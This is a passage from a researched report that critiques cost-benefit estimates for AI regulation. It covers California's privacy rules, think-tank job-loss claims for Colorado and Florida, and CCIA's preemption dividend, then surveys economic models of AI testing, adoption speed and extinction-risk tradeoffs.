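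The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey, in which data breaches cost that much more than average at organisations with serious failures to comply with regulations. Behnke and colleagues used it as the share of all seven crimes that audits and risk assessments would prevent. The survey compared different organisations, and it doesn't show that an audit would make a non-compliant organisation compliant. Still, at the 20% reporting rate, the package breaks even if the rules prevent a little under 5% of losses, so the 12.6% could be more than double the true share and the benefits would still exceed the costs.

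Genest and Williams also found a contradiction in the baseline. Behnke and colleagues said a complete risk assessment typically takes months, but they counted only 120 hours of work for each one because existing law already implied most of the effort. They counted no loss from data uses that businesses would have to stop, because they said existing law already forbade those uses. If businesses were already doing nearly all of what the new rules require, the rules can't also cause a large fall in cybercrime.

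Other objections, which are fair, concern cost. The hourly wages leave out benefits such as health insurance, which Genest and Williams say would add 30% or more. The consultants put this omission at over $1 billion. The count of businesses leaves out firms in other states that sell to Californians, which the consultants say could add several billion dollars to first-year costs. The assessment also includes little about the recurring work of handling decisions by hand for people who opt out, for which the consultants give no separate figure.

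### The $400 billion calculation

California law requires these assessments to consider incentives for innovation. Behnke and colleagues addressed these in one short paragraph, saying that restricted firms can be expected to invest in differentiating their products. They did not estimate the value of the forgone gains from AI.

At the other extreme, Genest and Williams applied to California Goldman Sachs' forecast that AI could raise global GDP by 7%, a figure based on the share of work tasks AI might automate. They calculated a gain of $400 billion a year by 2036. They wrote that policies that stifled "even a small fraction" of automated decision-making would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, far more than the rules' real savings.

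The $400 billion implies a state economy of about $5.7 trillion in 2036. Goldman Sachs' 7% is a gain the world would reach eventually, and California would not necessarily reach it by 2036. It also covers every use of AI, including writing code and designing drugs, while the rules concern only software that makes decisions about people. If such software produced a tenth of AI's gain, a rule would have to eliminate half of that software's gain to reduce AI's total gain by 5%.

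The table repeats the calculation for different fractions of the gain lost, using Goldman Sachs' estimate of 7% and a gain of 1%, which is close to what Acemoglu and the Congressional Budget Office expect over a decade.

| Share of AI's gain lost to the rules | Yearly loss if the gain is 7% ($400 billion) | Yearly loss if the gain is 1% ($57 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $400 million | $57 million |
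| 1% | $4 billion | $570 million |
| 5% | $20 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 10% | $40 billion | $5.7 billion |

The cost reaches "tens of billions" only if the high forecast is right and the rules forfeit about 5% or more of AI's benefit. With a 1% gain, losing even a tenth of the benefit comes to less than $6 billion. The estimates vary sevenfold across each row with the forecast and a hundredfold down each column with the fraction lost, and the consultants offered no evidence for any fraction. Nobody has measured that fraction for rules like these, and it can't be estimated from the survey of managers' AI plans.

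The forgone gain would come mostly from the automated-decision rules, while the savings would come mostly from the audits. A large enough loss would therefore be a reason to drop the automated-decision rules and keep the audits.

### Asking chatbots what compliance costs

Rinehart (2025) tried another way of checking official cost estimates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a company would need to comply with two of the California rules and a proposed federal rule requiring developers of advanced AI models to report quarterly to the Commerce Department.

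| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reporting by AI developers | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

The evidence only weakly supports Rinehart's conclusion that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. ChatGPT's estimate for automated decisions was below the official range, and the highest answer for that rule was nine times the lowest. The official 120 hours covers only the work that the new rule adds, whereas a chatbot playing a compliance officer may well have estimated the whole job. The exercise also has no measured cost to check the answers against. A better test would compare the models' and agencies' estimates for older rules with the costs economists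 have since measured.

Separately, his totals look about ten times too high. From the official numbers, he calculates that the automated-decision rules would cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years at present value. But those numbers, $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each of the next nine, add up to $2 billion to $3 billion before discounting. His range for risk assessments is off by a similar factor, and his totals based on the chatbots' hours probably are too.

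The disagreement about hours hardly matters for the federal rule, because officials expected at most 15 companies to report. Even at Claude's figure of 1,140 hours per company and a wage of $150 an hour, all 15 together would pay about $2.6 million a year. Hours matter far more for a rule that covers thousands of businesses.

### The rules California adopted

The agency's board approved a narrower package 5–0 on 24 July 2025, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The automated-decision rules now apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision. The agency dropped behavioural advertising and AI model training as triggers for these rules. A business can avoid them by assigning each decision to a reviewer who understands the software's output and has the power to overrule it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center,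 an advocacy group, complained that the agency had hollowed out the risk assessments, while the industry group TechNet still found the package too broad. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lowers the estimated ten-year cost of the rules from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Some of the drop comes from changes to the rules. The agency also decided that every business should already be using a cybersecurity framework under existing law, so it cut its estimate of the hours needed for every audit by 30%. This repeats the contradiction in the baseline, because it lowers the estimated cost of audits but not the estimated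 amount of crime they prevent.

The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, although the rules had become weaker and the audits would start later. The estimate rose mainly because the period it covered moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, replacing a year with $1.5 billion in benefits with one with $111 billion. For the years covered by both estimates, the benefits fell from about $185 billion to $171 billion. The agency must also have kept the faulty growth rates, since the saving in 2037 would be only about $7 billion under the corrected ones.

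The table of alternatives also went out of date. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the "less stringent" alternative costs $7.8 billion, $3 billion more than the rules the agency adopted, apparently because the table compares the new rules with variants of the old ones.

The agency now expects 5,233 businesses, a tenth of those the privacy law covers, to comply with the automated-decision rules, at a cost of $448 million over ten years. It still puts no money value on the discrimination or other harm the rules might prevent. To cover compliance costs alone, the rules would have to prevent about $45 million of harm a year, or a little over $1 per Californian. Forgone gains could easily exceed that, since losing a thousandth of AI's benefit would cost $57 million in 2036 on the low forecast.

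## Estimates used in campaigns for and against regulation

The best-known American estimates of what AI rules would cost come from business groups and think tanks that oppose the rules. Each headline total depends on an economic model or official projection and on an assumed percentage. Supporters of regulation tend to argue from forecasts, which could also be wrong, that AI's gains will be small or that its effects will be huge and fast.

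### Colorado: 40,000 jobs and $7 billion

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on AI. It covered systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. Firms using them would have had to manage the risk of discrimination, assess each system every year and tell people when AI was involved. In *Unintended Costs*, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) estimated that in 2030 alone the state would have roughly 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less output because of the law. They wrote for the Common Sense Institute, which calls itself non-partisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise".

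They assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors: finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They then entered that increase into REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, in which higher costs make Colorado firms less competitive and push business to other states. They offered no evidence for the 1%. They said they chose it partly to show that even a minimal burden could do significant damage.

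Judging by other numbers in the same study, 1% seems far from minimal. Young and colleagues estimated that all the state's employers together would spend at most $99.4 million a year on complying in their hiring and staff management, which would mean 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. At that ratio, a loss of 40,000 jobs implies about $2.7 billion a year in costs. California is a much larger state, and its regulator expected the first, broader draft of its automated-decision rules to cost $835 million in the first year. Colorado's law also covered smaller firms, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

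The $7 billion is also the wrong measure of loss because it includes sales between firms and so counts the same value more than once. The study estimates lost GDP at just over $4 billion. Part of that is business moving to other states, which is a loss to Colorado but not to the country.

The study's second headline estimate, for AI developers, is a loss of 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion of GDP in 2030. Young and colleagues started from an early estimate that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, cut the money raised in an average venture deal by 39.6%. They applied that to Colorado's venture capital and got a loss of 764 jobs and $143 million. They then assumed that the Colorado law would also cut the whole technology sector's contribution to growth by 40%, which made the loss about 40 times as large. Nothing in the GDPR research supports that step, since a fall in venture funding does not imply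 an equal fall in the output of every technology firm.

The study mostly leaves out consumers, as noted in its introduction. The law was meant to prevent discrimination against consumers, so the term r × H is missing from the sum.

### How an assumed 1% became a projection

In *The $38 Billion Mistake*, a brief for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Longe claimed that strict AI rules would cost the state $38 billion a year for a decade. He used OG-USA, an open-source model of the national economy, and applied the percentage changes it projected to Florida's projected output. He assumed that red tape would make businesses 1% less efficient and that workers would also become less productive, high earners most of all.

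Longe did not tie these losses to the requirements of any particular law. One of the Florida proposals he mentioned would only have required AI tools to disclose the origin of the content they generate, and that rule would be very unlikely to make every business in the state 1% less efficient.

The losses also come implausibly early. Longe estimates that Florida's GDP would already be 1.9% lower in 2026, but the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects AI to add only about 1% to national output by 2036. A rule that only limits the use of AI can't destroy gains that AI has not yet produced. Longe could defend the estimate only by arguing that AI was already adding at least 1.9% to Florida's output, or that compliance alone would cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

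Longe also misread his own results. He wrote that the state would lose 54,000 jobs every year and that a 1.4% annual fall in wages would compound. His table gives each year's total gap from the baseline, not new losses. The jobs gap shrinks from 64,100 in 2026 to 47,500 in 2035. Wages end the decade 1.58% below the baseline, but a 1.4% annual fall compounded over ten years would leave them 13% lower.

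Young and colleagues used Longe's 1% in a side calculation for Colorado, noting that it was "based solely on an empirical assumption". They defended its size by citing forecasts that AI would add between 0.1% and 1.5% to productivity growth. Those forecasts cover AI's entire gain, so using one as the loss from a rule assumes that the rule eliminates most or all of that gain.

The Common Sense Institute had assumed a 1% decline in productivity from the Colorado law, but Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote that the institute "projects" it, in an article for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. Using the REMI economic model, they estimated that the same decline nationwide could reduce employment by up to 713,000 jobs and GDP by $53.7 billion by 2030.

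Those totals are too low to fit the assumption. National GDP in 2030 will be about $36 trillion, so 1% lower productivity would cost about $360 billion even if nobody lost a job. Using a similar assumption, Longe estimates that Florida alone would lose $37 billion that year, and the national economy is more than 17 times the size of Florida's. Crenshaw and Richards may have applied the 1% to only some industries or phased it in, but they don't explain their settings.

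They also wrote that copying Colorado's law nationwide could slow small firms' AI investment by 0.17% and cost 92,000 jobs. That is a lot of jobs for such a small change. The article doesn't give a source for the 0.17%, but it may be the 17% fall in EU venture deals from the Colorado study, written as a fraction (0.17) and then labelled as a percentage.

Job counts are a poor measure of a rule's cost. Young and colleagues found that lower productivity initially raises employment in the REMI model, because firms need more people to produce the same output. An advocate could choose an earlier year from the same model run and truthfully report that the law creates jobs.

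### The $600 billion dividend

In November 2025, Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws, a step known as preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. That total combines $561 billion of extra tax revenue with $39 billion of savings on government contracts.

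CCIA calculated the $561 billion in federal revenue without an economic model. It took the Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, spread the gain evenly over ten years, and multiplied the total extra GDP, $3.24 trillion, by 17.3%, the historical share of GDP that the federal government collects.

CCIA labelled GDP with AI's forecast gain "with federal preemption" and used GDP without that gain as the baseline, so it wrongly credited preemption with the entire gain. Penn Wharton's forecast estimates the effect of AI, not of preemption, and its adoption curve is based on earlier technologies that spread under ordinary regulation. CCIA itself argued only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year window, but it counted all of them as gains from preemption.

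CCIA called its estimate conservative because it had used the lowest of four forecasts, but the CBO soon published a lower one. Replacing CCIA's gain with one that builds up to 1% by 2035 cuts the revenue from $561 billion to about $375 billion. The table also varies the share of the gain that state laws would destroy, which CCIA set at 100%. The last column uses Goldman Sachs' forecast of a 15% gain, on the generous assumption that it arrives by 2035.

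| Share of AI's gain lost without preemption | Gain of 1% (CBO) | Gain of 1.5% (CCIA's choice) | Gain of 15% (Goldman Sachs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $375 billion | $561 billion | $5.6 trillion |
| 10% | $38 billion | $56 billion | $561 billion |
| 1% | $4 billion | $6 billion | $56 billion |

Combining Goldman's forecast with a 10% loss would also produce CCIA's $561 billion. That claim would at least be coherent, but it would need evidence that state laws destroy a tenth of AI's value. American firms' use of AI has kept rising since CCIA wrote, with no federal override of those laws in force, which is hard to reconcile with a loss anywhere near 100%.

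The tax rate is also doubtful. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports a Yale model in which a slow AI boost barely changes federal revenue in 2030, while rapid growth of 3.3% a year, with a falling share of income going to workers, adds $216 billion. CCIA estimates a gain of only 0.75% of GDP for 2030, much closer to the slow case, yet expects $47 billion of revenue that year. The CBO's projections also already include AI's contribution without assuming any override of state laws, so only growth beyond that could be credited to a preemption bill.

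The $39 billion rests on another guess, that preemption would raise AI use among contractors by 20%. CCIA multiplied that 20% by a 15% productivity boost from its own research to get a 3% saving on the $1.3 trillion it expected the federal government to spend on professional services over the decade. But the saving is 3% only if use rises by 20 percentage points. If use rises by a fifth from 41%, the share of American workers who had used generative AI at work in late 2025, the saving is 1.2%, or about $16 billion.

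| Claim | Sponsor | Method | AI gain assumed | Loss assumed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado: 40,000 jobs, $7 billion | Common Sense Institute | REMI | None stated | 1% higher costs in six sectors | Most effects on consumers |
| Florida: $38 billion a year | James Madison Institute | OG-USA | None stated | 1% lower business efficiency, plus less productive workers | All benefits of rules |
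| US: 713,000 jobs, $53.7 billion | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | REMI | None stated | 1% lower productivity | Benefits of the law; model settings |
| US: $600 billion for the federal budget | CCIA | Arithmetic on CBO projections | 1.5% of GDP by 2035 | All of the gain, plus lower AI use by contractors | Harm that state laws prevent |

### What happened to the laws

Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and a working group of businesses and consumer advocates negotiated a replacement. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May 2026 the state replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Firms no longer have to write a risk management policy or assess each system's impact. They must still give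 notice and, when a decision goes against someone, explain it, let the person correct wrong data and offer a human review.

Nobody can now check the estimate of 40,000 jobs against events. It also can't be used to work out how much the change saved, because the 1% was not built up from the costs of particular duties. If impact assessments had been costed separately, an analyst could have subtracted them. The figures are still cited even though the law is gone. In June the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) published an article citing a loss of $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs by 2030, which matches the estimate for developers. The James Madison Institute has also repeated its $38 billion as something it "calculated", without mentioning in that passage the assumption behind it.

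In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in *A view from DC* that the new Colorado law is due to start on 1 January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may already override the state law.

Congress has tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it failed in the Senate, where the Republican Marsha Blackburn led the opposition. The version that CCIA promoted for that year's defence bill also failed. In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of House members drafted a three-year override (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July one of them, Jay Obernolte, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan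 bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By September Senate negotiators wanted to combine an override with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress had dozens of AI bills before it that month, including those proposals (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

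CCIA compared state rules with no state rules, but the later proposals require a different comparison for estimates of preemption. A federal law that replaced state rules with audits and a power to block releases would have its own compliance costs and forgone gains. Blocking one leading model could cost more than many state notice requirements.

### Arguing from small gains

One argument for regulation is that if AI will add little to the economy, a rule that slows it gives up little. This argument usually relies on Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise GDP by about 1.1% in ten years. Losing 1% of the gain costs more than 13 times as much under Goldman Sachs' forecast as under Acemoglu's, so if his forecast is too low, supporters who relied on it could back a rule that does far more harm than good.

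The argument is safer if it rests on s, the share of the gain lost. Even on Goldman's forecast, a rule that forfeits 0.1% of the gain costs $20 billion over a decade. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* in effect argues this way when it answers complaints about a patchwork of state laws by pointing out that carmakers and other consumer industries have long coped with local rules. That reply doesn't depend on how much AI will be worth, but it assumes that software firms can adapt as easily as carmakers.

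Small economic gains from AI can also imply small harms. Someone who expects little from AI because the systems are not very capable should expect few of them to help terrorists build weapons. They can still consistently worry about a bad hiring tool, which may reject qualified people without saving the employer much.

Acemoglu himself argues instead that governments should steer AI towards helping workers because he thinks developers are trying to replace them, and he called the pursuit of human-level AI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). In July 2026 he told a reporter that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim, *AI & Tech Brief*, 2026).

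That is in tension with his forecast that AI will affect only 4.6% of the economy's tasks over ten years. If AI took over 10% of tasks at the same 15% saving, productivity would rise by about 1.5% instead of 0.7%. He may now expect more automation than he did in 2024, in which case his estimate of the gain should rise too. Or he may expect AI to displace workers without saving firms much. In that case, a lower productivity forecast strengthens his case for steering, because there is less extra output with which to compensate workers who lose their jobs.

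### Arguing from large and fast effects

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a three-paragraph statement (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). They warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of AI and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, which had nearly 2,000 signatures within two days.

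The signatories disagree widely about the size of AI's economic gains. Brynjolfsson believes that productivity gains from AI have begun to show in national statistics, while Acemoglu's forecast is among the lowest any economist has published. They could sign the same text because it predicts only what "may" and "could" happen and names no rule, which also means nobody can work out its cost or benefit. Axios notes that the organisers won such broad agreement by keeping it "tight and vague".

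If AI adds only 1% to GDP, preparing for a transformation will have cost fairly little. Governments will have spent money on research and institutions they didn't much need, and a rule that slowed AI slightly will have forgone little output. The argument is easier to challenge if the forecast is right, because a badly designed rule forgoes more when AI's gains are larger. Signatories who expect a transformation can reply that the harms would be larger too. That may well be true, but the statement doesn't estimate the gains or the harms, and a forecast of huge effects doesn't by itself favour strict rules.

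The case for acting now depends more on how fast AI changes the economy than on how much. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia at the AI company Anthropic, argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". If the same changes took thirty years, governments could watch early effects and correct their mistakes, and acting now would be much less urgent.

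John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His objection is about what regulators know, so it does not depend on how much AI turns out to be worth. It is stronger against steering the technology than against safety rules. Congress did regulate steamboat boilers, in 1838 and again in 1852, after explosions had killed many passengers.

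The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration by AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government, argues that AI's capability is accelerating exponentially while governance lags behind. An error in a GDP forecast wouldn't weaken that argument, because a model could become dangerous well before firms have reorganised enough to profit from it. An error about capability would weaken it, but not the declaration's further point that AI is already doing harm.

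### Arguments that need no forecast

Many arguments for and against regulation do not depend on how much AI will add to GDP. Blackburn opposed the 2025 moratorium because it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" while states stood by. Someone who thinks employers must not reject applicants because of their race will think so whether AI adds 1% or 15% to output, although the forecast may affect which safeguards are worth their cost.

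Opponents of state laws make similar arguments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz relies mainly on the constitutional limit on states burdening trade with one another. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, it argues that some state bills impose costs far beyond the state's borders, and that small developers can't keep their products out of a single state. It accepts that states should regulate harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. Its claim that the out-of-state costs "far outweigh local benefits" needs evidence about compliance and harm, not growth.

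The Cato Institute's *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* is a partial exception. A rule that discourages any useful AI has an opportunity cost, whatever the size of AI's total economic gain. But whether that cost outweighs a particular rule's benefits depends on the forecast.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on the Chamber's behalf that businesses will see final rules only shortly before the new law starts in January, and that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. He asks for that analysis and at least twelve months to comply. This is the Chamber's strongest complaint about Colorado, and it does not rely on the Chamber's national totals. Colorado could meet the request for analysis with an ordinary compliance-cost estimate.

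## Economic models of when to regulate

Most campaign estimates put a monetary value on either AI's gains or its harms, but not both. Since 2023, economists have built formal models in which both are uncertain and worked out what a regulator should do under each set of assumptions. Nobody has fitted these models to data on AI, so they are more useful for identifying what a decision depends on than for recommending a particular rule.

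### Testing and liability

A developer may want to release a product that society would be better off without. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who decides how novel to make an AI system. The more novel it is, the less anyone can say about its side effects. Let B be the total benefit to users, V the expected harm to each person and N the number of people other than the developer. The developer can charge users the full benefit but suffers only its own share of the harm, so

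the developer releases the system untested if B > V

society gains from an untested release only if B > (N + 1) × V

If the system is worth $100 million and a million people are exposed to it, society should accept an untested release only if the expected harm is below about $100 per person. The developer would release it unless it expected to lose $100 million itself. Real developers also worry about reputation and lawsuits, so the gap between these two thresholds is narrower.

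The developer can instead try the system on a small group first, which reveals the harm, but everyone else misses the benefits in the meantime. Guerreiro and colleagues find that official approval after such a test doesn't stop the developer from taking on projects that are too risky. Approval blocks the systems that turn out badly, but the developer still values the approved ones more than society does.

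Making the developer pay for all the harm would solve the problem, except that a firm can't pay more than it has. If the most it can lose is its revenue, it will give too little weight to very large harms when it decides whether to test. Combining this limited liability with compulsory testing gives the best outcome whenever testing is worth the delay. A short test costs little, as the earlier calculation of a one-month delay to AI's gains also suggests.

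The result depends on testing that reveals every risk. A small trial would probably show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but could easily miss a failure that happens once in ten million uses. Liability also does little to deter developers from risking a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to sue. In the version published by Portugal's central bank, Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers don't hold back systems that harm their own users, for instance by manipulating them.

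The effect of a rule also depends on which company in the supply chain it applies to. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer who builds a general system and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Each can pay to make it safer, and safer products earn more. Suppose each unit of safety brings in $4 million, shared equally, and adding x units costs x² million dollars. Without a rule, each adds one unit, for a total of two. If the government then requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The developer's profit rises from $3 million to $3.6 million, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

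In that case r, the share of harm the rule prevents, is negative. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards on both firms avoid the problem. A strict enough standard on the specialist would also avoid it in this example, as long as the specialist could still make a profit.

### Waiting to learn about harms

A regulator who doesn't know whether AI will prove harmful can slow its spread and watch. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out when this is worthwhile. Each sector of the economy can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new one may cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. A sector should switch once

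Q_new − Q_old > m × [Q_old / (d − g_old) + (D − 1) × Q_new / (d − g_new)]

Q is the sector's yearly output with each technology, and g is the rate at which that output grows. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's output with the new technology, and d is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from switching to the new technology. On the right, m is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracket is what the sector then loses permanently, which is the old output it can't return to and the damage in excess of what it produces.

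Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so m falls and more sectors should switch. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later.

Surprisingly, if damage exceeds output and grows along with the technology, a faster-growing technology (one with a higher g_new) should eventually spread more slowly. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and there is a 20% chance that the new one is dangerous. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Under the formula, 29% of sectors should be using the new technology after 30 years in the slower-growth case, compared with 14% in the faster-growth case.

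The result depends heavily on the example's 4% discount rate. With growth of 3.8%, the discount rate exceeds growth by only 0.2 percentage points, so each dollar of yearly excess damage counts as a loss of $500. With growth of 2.6%, it counts as $71. At a 7% discount rate, one of the two rates in the US government's 2003 manual, the result reverses, and after 20 years the faster technology should be in every sector and the slower one in only 40% of sectors. At 3%, the manual's other rate, the formula gives no answer for the faster technology because its future output has infinite value. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where damage is smaller than output.

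A more robust finding is that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. A tax set for each sector could correct this, but to set it a regulator would need to know the damage in every sector. A cruder policy is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make high-risk ones wait. This policy resembles the EU AI Act's separate treatment of high-risk uses.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms come to light only through use. There are two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each and, with probability p, also a larger damage D. If it is harmful, the chance that the first period reveals this equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. If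 adoption is reversible and f is the weight on the second period, full adoption at once is best when

p ≤ (1 + f) × b / (D + f × b)

Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the preceding line of the proof gives a plus. With b = 1, D = 4 and f = 0.9, adopting AI is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 39%. Without learning, the limit would be 25%. Some uses that would otherwise seem too risky are worth trying because society can stop if they go wrong.

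If adoption is irreversible, the same numbers justify full adoption only when the chance of harm is below 15%. At 20%, the best choice is to adopt about 69% of possible uses and wait for more information. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since the right assumption depends on the type of harm. Employers' use of hiring software can reveal bias that laboratory tests missed. Experts can test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen before its release, and learning this from use would be disastrous.

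Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both ways of learning. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the firm may learn, by capping the firm at the path the regulator would choose with its own information and revising the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that goes slower than the cap has probably seen a reason for caution, and since it is biased towards speed, the delay should benefit society too.

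Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota. Another advantage of the new cap is that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. The regulator still needs to estimate the gains and harms to set the cap. The guarantee protects against ignorance of what the firm knows, but a regulator who starts with a bad forecast of G will still set the cap at the wrong level.

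### How much risk to accept for growth

The models so far measure gains and harms in the same units and simply add them up. That works badly for a catastrophe that could kill everyone, because people can't spend extra income if they are dead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, it is worth continuing with AI as long as

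yearly chance of extinction × v ≤ yearly growth from AI

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average spending. In the United States today v is about 6, since official valuations imply about $250,000 for a year of life and people spend about $40,000. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 2% yearly chance of extinction, the left side is 12% and society should stop at once. If the chance is 1%, the left side is 6% and it should continue.

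How long society should keep running AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income is worth as much as the last. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the last, and if γ is 3, a quarter. As people get richer, v rises, because further income adds little while life is still worth living. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction and γ = 1, society should run AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the total risk has reached one in three. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when incomes are up 57% and the total risk is 4%.

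Jones also considers a one-time risk, taken when AI is adopted. The table gives the highest such risk worth accepting. The rows with 10% growth or unlimited income are his, and the others come from putting different inputs into his formula. The table assumes that without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| What AI brings, permanently | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
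| Growth of 2.1% a year | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Growth of 3.5% a year | 9.5% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited income at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| No extra growth, death rate halved | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Growth of 10% a year, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 27% |

The first two rows add 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to growth, roughly the Congressional Budget Office's allowance for AI and Goldman Sachs' forecast. Both of those cover about a decade, whereas in the table the added growth lasts forever. Moving from the low forecast to the high one raises the acceptable risk about tenfold. If γ is 2 or more, further gains matter much less. Going from 10% growth to unlimited income raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. For decisions about catastrophic risk, then, the dispute between Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs matters more than the dispute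 about whether growth could become explosive.

Longer lives matter most, and almost equally for every γ. Extinction and ordinary death both take away a person's remaining years, so a lower death rate can directly offset a risk of extinction. Someone who expects AI to double life expectancy to 200 years could accept an extinction risk of about one in four even with no economic gain. None of the forecasts of G includes this benefit.

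These risks look alarmingly high, partly because Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, because extinction also ends every future generation. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". He also leaves out the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer.

### Paying to make AI safer

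That option is the subject of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than average yearly output per head. How much to spend depends on

share of income spent on safety / share left for consumption = e × risk × value of life

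where e is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% rise in spending, and the value of life is in years of consumption, about 180. With a risk of 1% and a cautious e of 0.01, society should spend about 1.8% of its income each year. In Jones's central case it should spend 15.8% a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Over 10 million simulations with varied assumptions the average was 8.1%. In a third of them the right amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it.

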